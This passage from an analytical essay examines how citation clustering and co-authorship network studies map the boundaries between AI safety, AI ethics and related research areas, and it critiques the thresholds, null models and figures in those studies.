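Rahkovsky and colleagues tried 20 starting values for the resolution and chose the result whose average cluster was closest to their target of several hundred articles, which gave 224,000 preliminary clusters. They dissolved those with fewer than 50 articles, which had changed between runs, and moved the articles to the remaining clusters they had the most links with, leaving 126,915. The typical cluster size was thus a design decision, and such a decision can limit what a map distinguishes. The main setting in *Topic Is Not Agenda* produced 73,477 clusters, and the ten largest each matched a recognisable sub-field, but the setting was too coarse to separate the research agendas within a single laboratory.

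Rahkovsky and colleagues used 1.6 million review articles to test their clusters, since a review usually covers one coherent topic. On average, only 24 percent of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. The topic of a single review therefore usually spans several clusters, so two concerns can be in separate clusters on this map and still belong to one subject.

### From 42 clusters to eight

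Toner and Acharya used their 25 search terms to find clusters of papers rather than individual safety papers. They kept any cluster in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained a term and at least half were AI research, which left 42 clusters. The 5 percent threshold was low enough to include clusters in which most authors used other words for the same problems.

Next, for each cluster, they read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from the previous five years: the ten most cited, the ten with the most citation links inside the cluster, and up to ten reviews. They dropped clusters that were mainly about other subjects, such as spelling correction, visual navigation and electronic health records, which left 13.

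Finally, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 clusters and estimated the share of relevant papers. They chose the sample sizes to give a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, which by the standard formula takes at most about 96 papers per cluster. They discarded clusters with an estimate below 40 percent, leaving eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

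| Cluster | Area | Contents | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3735 | Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| 48621 | Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| 83739 | Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| 9891 | Interpretability | Making models easier to understand, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
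| 17893 | Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| 5424 | Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| 24156 | Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| 78510 | Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The brief gives two figures for each of the last two clusters, one in its main text and one in its methods appendix. The gap is trivial for cluster 78510, but for cluster 24156 it is 25 points, which is too large to be sampling error, and the brief does not explain it. Both figures are above the 40 percent cut-off, so the choice of clusters is unaffected. But cluster 24156 is the most relevant of the three reward-learning clusters by the higher figure and the least relevant of all eight by the lower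 one. The main-text figures give an estimate of about 2,900 relevant papers out of 4,039 on reward learning, and the appendix figures give about 2,550.

Any cut-off between 30 and 55 percent would have kept the same eight clusters. The five rejected clusters all came from the interpretability search, and their estimates ran from 12 to 28 percent. Two of them were hard to judge. One dealt with disentanglement, which means training models so that their internal features correspond more clearly to things in the world. This makes models easier to interpret, but researchers often pursue it for other reasons. The other dealt with language processing, and included both studies of how neural networks represent language and work aimed only at better performance.

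Robustness was the most cohesive of the three areas. Its largest cluster held 72 percent of the robustness papers and was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which some papers in the other two clusters also studied. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the topic's prestige had led researchers to neglect related problems.

The three areas also grew differently. The robustness clusters had almost no papers from before 2014, then grew slowly from around 2015 and rapidly from around 2017. Interpretability grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s. Reward learning already had a steady output in the early 2010s, and its later growth was less sharp. American researchers led in all three areas. Chinese output in robustness grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, though American papers still clearly outnumbered Chinese ones. The European Union came second in the other two areas. These look like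 three literatures with separate histories that Toner and Acharya grouped under one label.

### The papers on AI risk

During the search, Toner and Acharya noticed another cluster, number 54141, which did not meet their criteria but which they described in an appendix. It had 1,268 papers. The four most cited works were, in order:

- Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book forecasting that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence within decades
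- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016)
- Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014)
- *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec

The rest covered AI risk, futurism, the philosophy of intelligence and public attitudes to AI, with a small amount of technical safety research. Toner and Acharya judged 41 percent of the papers relevant to safety, just enough to pass their final test. The cluster had failed an earlier test because fewer than half of its papers counted as AI research. That test strongly favours computer science, so a cluster that mixed AI with philosophy was likely to fail it. In CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science*, computer science accounts for 95 percent of the clusters in which 50 to 75 percent of papers are about AI, but only 59 percent of those in which 10 to 25 percent are.

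This cluster is the brief's most informative result about the boundary of AI safety. Amodei and colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems* to turn philosophical worries about AI into technical problems that other AI researchers could work on. About four years later, it was still grouped on the map with Kurzweil, Bostrom and Moravec, outside the clusters on adversarial examples, interpretability and reward learning.

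All three reward learning clusters belonged to the wider study of how people and robots interact. Their most cited paper was a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstrations. The next two, from 2004 and 2000, were early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, and both are older than most of the safety literature. Toner and Acharya concluded that reward learning fitted the idea of AI safety more awkwardly than the other two areas did. However, *Science mapping*, an encyclopedia article on such clustering methods, points out that they measure association and do not establish that one subject is a kind of another. The clusters show that people who worked on reward learning mostly cited robotics research, but their methods could still be useful for alignment.

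The separate clusters are good evidence that writing about AI risk and technical work on robustness had not become one literature by about 2020, but they don't reliably show how many citations there were between the two.

The map gives *Concrete Problems* a single position, however widely researchers cited it. That position may not be in the cluster with which the paper has the most links, because the modularity formula adjusts for the size of each cluster. Suppose a paper has 40 links to a large robustness cluster and 30 to a small risk cluster, and chance alone would give it 20 and 2. The surplus is 20 for robustness and 28 for risk, so the program puts the paper in the risk cluster. Toner and Acharya do not report how the citations to *Concrete Problems* were distributed.

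Nor do they report the links between whole clusters, although the map has a measure for them. Rahkovsky and colleagues define the strength of cluster A's connection to cluster B as:

strength = citations between A and B ÷ all citations between A and other clusters

The strength of the connection between two clusters depends on which cluster's outside citations it is measured against. If 200 citations joined the risk cluster to the adversarial-examples cluster, they would be 5 percent of the risk cluster's outside citations if it had 4,000, but only 0.5 percent of the other cluster's if it had 40,000. Technical work could then matter a good deal to people writing about risk, while most technical researchers hardly noticed the risk literature. Without such figures, a reader cannot tell whether the two clusters were nearly isolated, connected mainly in one direction, or fairly well connected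 but more densely linked within each cluster than between them.

The map also omits much of the writing where people might have connected the two. Rahkovsky and colleagues left out more than half of their 237.6 million unique documents because they could find no citations or references for them. Alignment researchers often publish in places that citation databases cover poorly. Besides forum posts, Kirchner and colleagues collected 372 full-length manuscripts that were not on arXiv, 420 newsletter summaries and 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews.

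Jehn and colleagues studied the same boundary, starting from research on existential risk. In July 2024 they collected the 3,437 documents in the open database OpenAlex that mentioned "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", the risk of a disaster that kills a large fraction of humanity. They clustered the documents by shared references and removed irrelevant ones, which left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. The AI cluster shared an especially large number of references with the cluster of founding texts, which includes Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk. They think this is probably because many early scholars of existential risk were particularly interested in AI.

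This supports the idea that writing on AI risk grew out of a wider literature about catastrophe. The AI cluster covered extinction, but a substantial part of it dealt with near-term risks, effects on society and the moral status of digital minds. The map includes only documents that contain one of the two phrases. This excluded most papers on adversarial examples, so the map cannot show how closely they were linked to the rest.

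### Matching clusters across years

Toner and Acharya's growth figures come from a single map of papers from all years. They can show a cluster growing but not two clusters merging or one dividing, because the program drew one set of boundaries for all years. Detecting a merger or split requires separate maps for successive periods and a rule for deciding which later cluster continues which earlier one.

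The usual rules measure how many papers two clusters share. Suppose an early cluster has 100 papers. On a later map, 60 of them are in cluster X, which has 80 papers, and 40 are in cluster Y, which has 200.

| Later cluster | Papers from the early cluster | Jaccard similarity | Share of the original papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (80 papers) | 60 | 60 ÷ (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Y (200 papers) | 40 | 40 ÷ (100 + 200 − 40) = 0.15 | 0.40 |

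If an analyst accepts matches at 0.3 or above, using Jaccard similarity would lead them to match the early cluster to X alone and report continuity. With the same papers and threshold, using the share of the original papers found in each cluster would lead them to match it to both X and Y and report a split. Jaccard similarity is lower for Y because Y is large, while the share of original papers doesn't depend on Y's remaining 160 papers.

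If those 160 papers all appeared after the first map, Y is a fast-growing offshoot of the early cluster. Counting only papers old enough to be on both maps reduces Y to 40 papers and raises its Jaccard similarity to 0.40, so Y counts as a split under both rules. If the 160 papers already belonged to another cluster, the similarity stays at 0.15, and 40 papers have moved from the early cluster into an established literature. An analyst looking for new fields would probably call only the first case a split. The second is just as interesting for the history of AI safety, since it is what would happen if part of the work on robustness moved into computer security.

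A map can also change because its makers rebuild it. In the August 2021 update that replaced the brief's original clusters, CSET added data to the Map of Science, adopted a more stable clustering method and renumbered every cluster. Toner and Acharya described the closest new clusters as fairly similar to the old ones but gave no overlap figures, so cluster 3735, on adversarial examples, may have moved almost whole into the new cluster 2381 or may have lost, say, 40 percent of its papers to another cluster. Either change would have resulted from the rebuild, not from anything researchers did.

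Two later rebuilds altered the map further. In July 2023 it still had more than 120,000 clusters. CSET's *Map of Science* (2023) describes that December's version, which had over 85,000. In 2025, ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* announced a new method that combines citations with the similarity of titles and abstracts. ETO changed the method because some clusters had contained articles on wildly different subjects, simply because one had cited another. It warns that the nearly 92,000 new clusters do not correspond one-to-one with the old ones. The new clusters also depend more on wording, so a safety paper and an ethics paper may now share a cluster partly because their abstracts are similar, which could again be an effect of AI writing tools.

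Clustering programs are partly random, so two runs on identical data can produce different clusters. ETO runs the algorithm five times and discards a link as unstable if the two papers share a cluster in fewer than three of the runs. Anyone comparing periods could similarly set a baseline by mapping one period repeatedly and counting the splits that appear by chance. A real split between periods should be larger than these.

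Between rebuilds, ETO adds new papers to the map about once a month, putting each in the existing cluster it cites most. It does not create or delete clusters until the next rebuild, so a new concern cannot have its own cluster before then, however quickly it grows.

Rebuilds also lag behind changes in the field. The program forms clusters using only articles more than 1,000 days old, then assigns newer articles to them. The 2025 rebuild therefore formed its clusters from articles published before roughly the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later papers on chatbots appear on the map but did not affect its boundaries.

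### Citations between safety and ethics papers

No published study appears to have mapped citations between AI safety and AI ethics papers over time. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) credits Roytburg and Miller with finding high "citation homophily" in both fields, but their network maps co-authorship, not citations. Silva and Oduro correctly describe their work as a co-authorship study. Silva and Oduro's own analysis classifies papers by topic and doesn't track citations. The citation network in *Four Years of FAccT* covers only one ethics conference.

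For *Who Cares About Trust*, its study of trustworthy AI, CSET searched AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms, including "safety", "fairness" and "privacy", and selected the 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used at least one of them. Of these, the three on robustness and the larger one on interpretability are the closest matches for clusters in the 2022 brief. Algorithmic fairness was also on CSET's list, but the citation data placed it in a separate cluster from robustness. ETO later picked out prominent AI safety clusters, which included data poisoning, explainable machine learning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Its definition of AI safety covered all of these subjects, but their citations still put them in different clusters.

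CSET also found AI papers that used "safety" in 9,120 clusters, compared with 958 for "fairness". Common words will always appear in more clusters, but the gap fits CSET's view that safety is a general aim across AI research, while fairness is closer to a research area.

After about 2017, the share of papers using at least one of the 13 terms rose from 25 to 57 percent in the adversarial-attacks cluster and from 42 to 63 percent in the explainable-AI cluster. Researchers in these existing areas appear to have started using the vocabulary of trustworthy AI, although clusters drawn once for all years tend to make any area look continuous. From keywords alone, the rise could have looked like the arrival of two new topics in trustworthy AI.

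Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide the most direct evidence on references between AI ethics and AI safety. They used a language model to check whether each paper in their collection referred to the other field. The model had the full text of all but 19 of the 3,555 papers. It classified 75 percent of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers as never referring to the other field. Most of the references it found were superficial. Only 163 papers, fewer than 5 percent, either engaged seriously with the other field's positions or connected the two fields' concerns.

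Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright (1.48 percent against 0.34 percent), for example by arguing that attention to future catastrophes hides harms that AI already causes. Safety papers more often mentioned ethical concerns alongside their own without examining them closely.

Technical robustness, the largest area in Toner and Acharya's brief, was almost absent from these exchanges between safety and ethics. About a fifth of the papers that did not engage with the other field dealt with robustness or resistance to attack. None of the 91 papers that engaged most seriously, by confronting the other field or trying to build a shared approach with it, dealt with either topic.

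These figures measure something looser than citation, because a paper that only names the other field counts as referring to it. The model also classified what belonged to that field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores for engagement by reading 272 papers themselves. Agreement was only moderate at first, at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements, so the higher figure is not a fully independent check. The percentages also combine all years, so they cannot show whether the fields were moving together or apart.

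The missing study is feasible because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotated collection and OpenAlex provides reference lists. ETO also offers its current clusters on Zenodo, a public data archive, but these mix citations with textual similarity, so reference lists would be better. For each year, an analyst could take safety papers' citations to earlier safety and ethics papers and find the share that goes to ethics papers. Dividing this by ethics papers' share of the earlier work would correct for the sizes of the two fields. If ethics papers made up 30 percent of the earlier work but received 6 percent of the citations, the ratio would be 0.2, and a rise towards 1 over the years would be evidence that the fields were merging. Ethics papers' citations would need a separate calculation, since researchers in one field may start reading the other's work before the reverse happens,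 or without it happening at all.

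## Who writes with whom across safety and ethics

Co-authorship is better evidence than citation that researchers belong to the same community, because writing a paper together usually takes months of shared work, while researchers can cite people they have never met. The main map of co-authorship across AI safety and AI ethics is by Roytburg and Miller, who used papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025.

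### Sorting people into two fields

Roytburg and Miller scored each of the 20,690 authors in their 6,442-paper dataset by combining the scores of that person's papers. A score of 1 again meant pure safety and 0 meant pure ethics. They then dropped everyone with only one paper because the full network was too sparse to analyse, which removed 78 percent of the authors and left 4,564.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
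|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| All authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 3,792 (18.3%) |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Fewer than a tenth of the papers mix safety and ethics vocabulary, but half of the authors in the network count as mixed. An author counts as mixed after writing one safety paper and one ethics paper, or just one mixed paper, however many other papers they have written. A network with this many mixed authors doesn't look like the "deeply insular structure" that Roytburg and Miller describe.

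Still, chance alone would produce even more mixed authors than the 51 percent observed. If each author had two papers drawn at random from the collection, both would be pure safety 20 percent of the time (0.446²) and both pure ethics 21 percent of the time (0.459²). The other 59 percent of authors would be mixed, and the share would be higher for authors with more papers. Researchers therefore do specialise, though far from completely.

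The labels are also rough. "Jailbreaking" is a safety keyword and "hate speech" an ethics one, so someone who studies how jailbreaks produce hate speech counts as mixed even if they have never worked with an ethics researcher. The two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, supplied 1,349 of the filtered papers, so at least 1,610 of the 2,959 pure ethics papers came from elsewhere. Language-processing conferences supplied a third of the whole collection, and the ethics keywords include "misinformation" and "content moderation", so many of the study's ethics authors are probably language-processing specialists who have never published at FAccT.

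### How many links stay within one field

Homophily in the author network was 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for links involving a safety author, and 68.2 percent for links involving an ethics author. Roytburg and Miller report that both of their null models, one with shuffled labels and one with rewired links, produced values this high less than 1 percent of the time.

Roytburg and Miller describe these links as joining people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which can't be right. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't share a paper, because it would count towards both their scores and make at least one of them mixed. A network of pure authors would therefore have a homophily of 100 percent. The three published percentages fit a network with only two kinds of author, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some mixed authors to a side, presumably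 the one their keywords favoured. If so, about five links in six join people who lean the same way.

The published percentages imply about 277 links between safety authors and 214 between ethics authors for every 100 links between the two groups. If authors were paired at random, with each group keeping its share of the links, about 51 percent of links would fall within a group. The actual figure of 83.1 percent is far higher.

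However, 51 percent is too low a baseline, because the labels and the links come from the same papers. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, everyone has three papers, and two co-authors share exactly one. If the shared paper is about safety, each co-author has a 3/4 chance of leaning towards safety, since only two ethics papers would outweigh it. The two end up on the same side with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5 percent, even though nobody chose their topics or co-authors. Shuffling labels among people would give 50 percent. Co-authors who share more of their papers would be on the same side even more often.

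Neither null model corrects for this, since both break the connection between a person's label and the papers that produced it. Shuffling the papers' labels and then recalculating each author's label would preserve that connection. Shuffling authors' labels works better for traits that don't depend on what someone has published. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the Computer Science* (2025) used this method to study race and gender in computer science co-authorship. It found strong homophily among White, East Asian and Indian researchers, but did not reproduce earlier findings that men favour male co-authors, possibly because earlier work had not controlled for the structure of the network.

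Roytburg and Miller's second network largely avoids the problem. Its points are papers, each labelled from its own text, and a link joins two papers that share an author. Homophily in this network was 71.2 percent, compared with about 52 percent by chance on the same calculation. Roytburg and Miller say this is lower than in the author network because a few authors connect many papers across the divide. Another possible reason is that the shared labels inflated the author network's figure. The paper network gives prolific authors extra weight, because someone with 40 papers creates 780 links, but it is decent evidence that people who write about one field tend to keep writing about it.

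The finding that most researchers stay on one side therefore still holds, but the 83.1 percent figure overstates how strongly they prefer colleagues from their own side.

### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

Two researchers who have never worked together may be linked by a shared co-author or a longer chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors and counted how many passed through the people with the most co-authors. The top 1 percent, about 46 people, were on 58.0 percent of the chains. Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors and counted again.

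| Authors removed | Top 1%: real network | Top 1%: shuffled labels | Top 1%: rewired links | Top 5%: real network | Top 5%: shuffled labels | Top 5%: rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
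| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With shuffled labels, the top 1 percent were still on 52.9 percent of the chains, because people with many co-authors lie on most of the short chains between any two groups, even random ones. Only the remaining five percentage points relate to safety and ethics. This difference is statistically significant but small, and for the top 5 percent it is under two points. The larger gap between the real and rewired networks shows that co-authorship is clustered, but the clusters could come from laboratories, countries or sub-fields.

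Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile, because the top 1 percent's share of the chains falls to zero once 100 authors are removed. It falls to zero in both null models too. The share probably falls to zero in each case because the top 1 percent contained only about 46 people, all of whom were among the 100 best-connected authors removed. If Roytburg and Miller had chosen a new top 1 percent from the remaining authors, its share would almost certainly have been above zero.

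The top 5 percent's share can fall without connections disappearing. When it drops from 88.1 to 50.8 percent, other people are carrying about half of the remaining chains. Roytburg and Miller write that the decline "far outpaces the decay in our null models", but the top 5 percent's share fell less in the real network (37 points) than with shuffled labels (39) or rewired links (59). The real network did lose more in one comparison, the top 1 percent's share after the first 50 removals, which fell by 45 points, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 35 with rewired links.

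A direct test of fragility would be to measure the largest group of authors that would stay connected if any one member left. *Collaboration in computer science* (2010) found that this group contained 61 percent of all computer science authors. Roytburg and Miller give no comparable figure for safety and ethics.

The paper's homophily figures are better evidence that a few people matter to the links between safety and ethics. Removing the 400 authors with the most co-authors raised homophily from 83.1 to 90.7 percent, so those authors had more than their share of these links. This supports part of the brokerage claim. The abstract wrongly attributes over 85 percent of the bridging connections to "5% of papers", when the figure refers to 5 percent of authors.

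### How far apart the authors are

Roytburg and Miller next measured reachability, the share of pairs connected by a chain of at most a given number of steps. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels. They conclude that something in the structure of the network impedes collaboration between the fields. An appendix to their preprint gives the figures for each kind of pair, which they left out of the version in the 2026 IASEAI proceedings.

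| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics author was more likely to be connected to a given safety author than to another ethics author. Cross-field pairs were less connected than same-field pairs on average only because safety authors were so well connected to one another. At seven steps, this gap between cross-field and same-field pairs was one percentage point and no longer statistically significant. Cross-field pairs were the least connected only at three steps, where few pairs of any kind were connected.

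The expected value of 21.5 percent also looks too high. Shuffling labels among a fixed set of people can't change the average reachability over all their pairs. Given the published numbers of pure safety and pure ethics authors, that average is 18.6 percent. Even if every mixed author counted as a safety author, it would be only 20.9 percent. The shuffled networks must therefore have included other people, probably mixed authors with no assigned side, who tend to have more papers and so more co-authors. The observed 16.9 percent is modestly below 18.6 percent.

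Roytburg and Miller also used a distance measure that accounts for repeated collaboration, so two people who have written four papers together are a quarter as far apart as two who have written one. Four-fifths of pairs of safety authors were within a distance of 6.0, while the same share of safety–ethics pairs was reached only at a longer distance. But this again compares cross-field pairs with pairs from safety, the better-connected field. Safety and ethics authors are somewhat further apart than expected by chance, mainly over short chains of co-authors.

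### A network of 200 safety papers

*What holds AI safety together*, the 2026 study of 200 hand-picked papers, shows how well connected safety researchers are to each other. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and over 95 percent of the authors belong to one connected component, meaning that a chain of co-authors links any two people in it. The study covers only safety research, so it can't show how far safety is from ethics.

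That figure is high but not unusual. *Who is the best connected scientist?* found that the largest component held around 80 or 90 percent of the authors in most of the scientific databases it studied. *Collaboration in computer science* put the figure for that field at 85 percent for conference papers and 77 percent for journal articles. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (Citron and Way, 2018) traced 50 topics in condensed matter physics and found that scattered teams had joined into one large network in at least 22 of them, though some topics never developed a dominant component.

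A single component can also contain a deep division. Two groups of 900 people would be in the same component if they shared one co-author. The students' search method also made connections more likely, because they searched the Google Scholar pages of prominent researchers, which would bring in papers that already had an author in common. The corpus has about nine distinct authors per paper, and every large team connects many people at once.

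The students found distinct clusters of academic and company authors, connected by people with several affiliations. They measured how much each person connected others by betweenness centrality, which is higher for people who lie on more of the shortest chains between others. Fewer than 10 percent of all authors in the corpus had multiple affiliations, but over 60 percent of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness did. Most had moved between sectors in mid-career.

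Part of this contrast comes from how many papers people wrote. Someone with a single paper has a betweenness of zero, because all of that person's co-authors are already linked to each other, and has little chance to show different affiliations on different papers. The two percentages suggest that most authors scored zero. Ten percent of 1,815 is about 180 people, who could make up 60 percent of a group of at most about 300, whereas a full quarter of the authors would be 454. A fairer comparison would include only authors with at least two papers. People who move between universities and companies probably do connect them, but the published figures exaggerate how unusual they are among active researchers.

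The students also built a network linking institutions that had written papers together. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were better connected. Institutions only slightly favoured partners of their own type, with an assortativity of 0.087 on a scale from −1 to 1. The students therefore describe AI safety as a "trading zone", in which universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while remaining independent.

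Readers on LessWrong objected that 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that including similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another objected that the students had relied on a canon taken from a few reading lists, and noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone had been cited by about 5,000 papers. Selecting papers from a canon favours well-known authors, who are likely to be well connected.

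Anna Thieser, one of the students, replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and that this was why they had asked for feedback. The students agreed that a larger, less selective corpus would be an important check and said they planned to try one. They had avoided keyword searches for fear of distorting a fragmented field, a reasonable concern given how Roytburg and Miller's keywords performed. They also accepted that universities might look too central, because people on fellowships at non-profits sometimes list their university as their affiliation. Until the larger corpus exists, the network describes the people who wrote well-known safety papers better than it describes the field.

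### Whether papers engage with the other field

Researchers can respond to each other's arguments without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such exchanges in their 3,555 papers. In the October 2026 version of their study, a language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how directly the paper addressed the other field's positions, and the integration score measured how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, so papers fall into four modes according to whether each score is high or low.

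| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

Of the papers with available full text, 95.4 percent were disengaged. This figure does not by itself show mutual neglect, because the standard for engagement was demanding. The other field's positions, or the tensions between the fields, had to be a major thread of the paper. An ethics paper on learning from human feedback, one of safety's main methods, received the lowest engagement score if it never discussed safety as a field. Most papers in any field solve a narrow problem and don't discuss a neighbouring field. Judging whether 95.4 percent is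 unusually high would require a comparable figure for another pair of fields, such as computer vision and robotics.

The differences between the fields were statistically significant for all three rare modes. Coexistence was the most common of the three. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to fall into it, and were also more likely to bridge the fields. Both differences arise mostly because safety papers refer to ethics more often than ethics papers refer to safety. Among papers that did refer to the other field, bridging was about equally common, at 5.4 percent for safety and 4.8 percent for ethics, and coexistence did not differ significantly, at 6.7 and 5.5 percent. The gap in confrontation remained large, with 5.5 percent of the ethics papers that mentioned safety rejecting its framing, compared with 0.9 percent of the safety papers that mentioned ethics.

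Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by reading 272 papers: the 172 it first put in a rare mode and 100 random papers from the rest. They agreed with the model less on integration than on engagement. Agreement on integration was 0.38 initially and 0.62 after they revised some of their own scores. Integration separates coexistence from disengagement and bridging from confrontation, so the sizes of the individual modes are less certain than the overall rarity of engagement.

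The small size of the check on disengaged papers also matters. If the model had misclassified 3 percent of these papers, the disengaged share would fall only to about 92.5 percent, but the number of papers in the rare modes would rise from 163 to roughly 264. The finding that engagement is rare is therefore fairly safe, but comparisons within the 163 papers rely on small, uncertain counts.

Papers that did engage mostly discussed the same subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a second model to group the risks and remedies in the 163 papers into 15 themes. The share of papers discussing each theme did not differ significantly between the two fields, and for 14 themes it did not differ significantly between the three modes either. Of the 1,254 recorded positions on a particular risk or remedy, 71 percent endorsed it, 26 percent accepted it with conditions, and 1.4 percent contested it. Even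 papers that reject the other field's framing seem to accept many of its concerns, although no person independently checked this part of the analysis.

### Shared topics, separate teams

Topics can spread between fields faster than working relationships do. A safety researcher can read about discrimination, add it to a list of risks and test for it without asking an ethics researcher to join the project. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data provide weak evidence of this. Papers in the three rare modes were more likely than disengaged ones to address discrimination and related harms (42 to 50 percent against 35 percent), but less likely to work on fairness methods (18 to 25 percent against 30 percent). This pattern is consistent with authors taking up the other field's problems more readily than its techniques, though the individual differences were not statistically significant after correction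 for multiple comparisons.

This gap between topics and teams also exists in fields with no comparable dispute. Choi (2026), in *Beyond coauthorship*, analysed 120,323 transport research papers and grouped their authors by similarity of text, which produced 23 topic communities, and by co-authorship, which produced 172. The match between the two groupings was 0.23, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Transport researchers who work on the same subject often belong to separate teams, which may simply reflect where they trained and whom they have met.

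Choi uses the term "phantom collaborators" for pairs of researchers whose papers are very similar but who are at least three steps apart in the co-authorship network. Choi identified such pairs from work up to 2019 and checked whether they became co-authors from 2020 to 2025. They did so 16 to 33 times as often as the comparison pairs, which included random pairs and pairs who had published in the same venue. If safety and ethics research are converging in topic, more co-authorship between the two fields may therefore follow after some years.

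Roytburg and Miller think that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their network can't establish this, because people who work on different problems would also form separate clusters. An analyst could use Choi's method to test the claim by comparing safety–ethics pairs with same-field pairs whose papers were equally similar and who were equally far apart in the network. If the cross-field pairs became co-authors less often, something other than subject matter would be keeping them apart.

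Collaboration between safety and ethics researchers may also be growing without showing up in the published network, which combines all six years. If 10 percent of 1,000 early links were between the two fields and 25 percent of 1,000 later ones were, the network would show only the combined figure of 17.5 percent. Dropping authors with one paper also removes most newcomers, whose papers still count in comparisons of abstracts' wording. Roytburg and Miller's homophily figure therefore describes the average separation among established authors from 2020 to 2025. It doesn't conflict with the finding that safety abstracts have moved closer to ethics ones over time.

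Roytburg and Miller want conferences to create joint tracks and doctoral events that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. Choi's results suggest that such events would be most productive for people who already work on similar problems but have never met.

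## How four concerns moved in or out of AI safety

Adversarial robustness, interpretability, learning from human feedback and fairness each had their own researchers before anyone counted them as part of AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) provides a baseline because it is limited to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Learning from human feedback is a response to scalable oversight, one of the paper's five problems. Fairness, security and transparency appear near the end in a list of related problems, with a one-line question and a few references for each. By that standard, only learning from human feedback was part of AI safety in 2016.

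### Topics at the major conferences

Two studies have sorted conference papers on AI safety by topic. The conference tracker on LessWrong covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and Silva and Oduro cover those three and seven others. The two studies' lists of topics are nearly identical.

| Topic | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 | 398 |
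| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards (filters and other protections around a model) | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (theory of idealised agents) | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
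| Control (containing models that may be untrustworthy) | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave) | 5 | 3 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Not listed | 91 |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | Not listed | 13 |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

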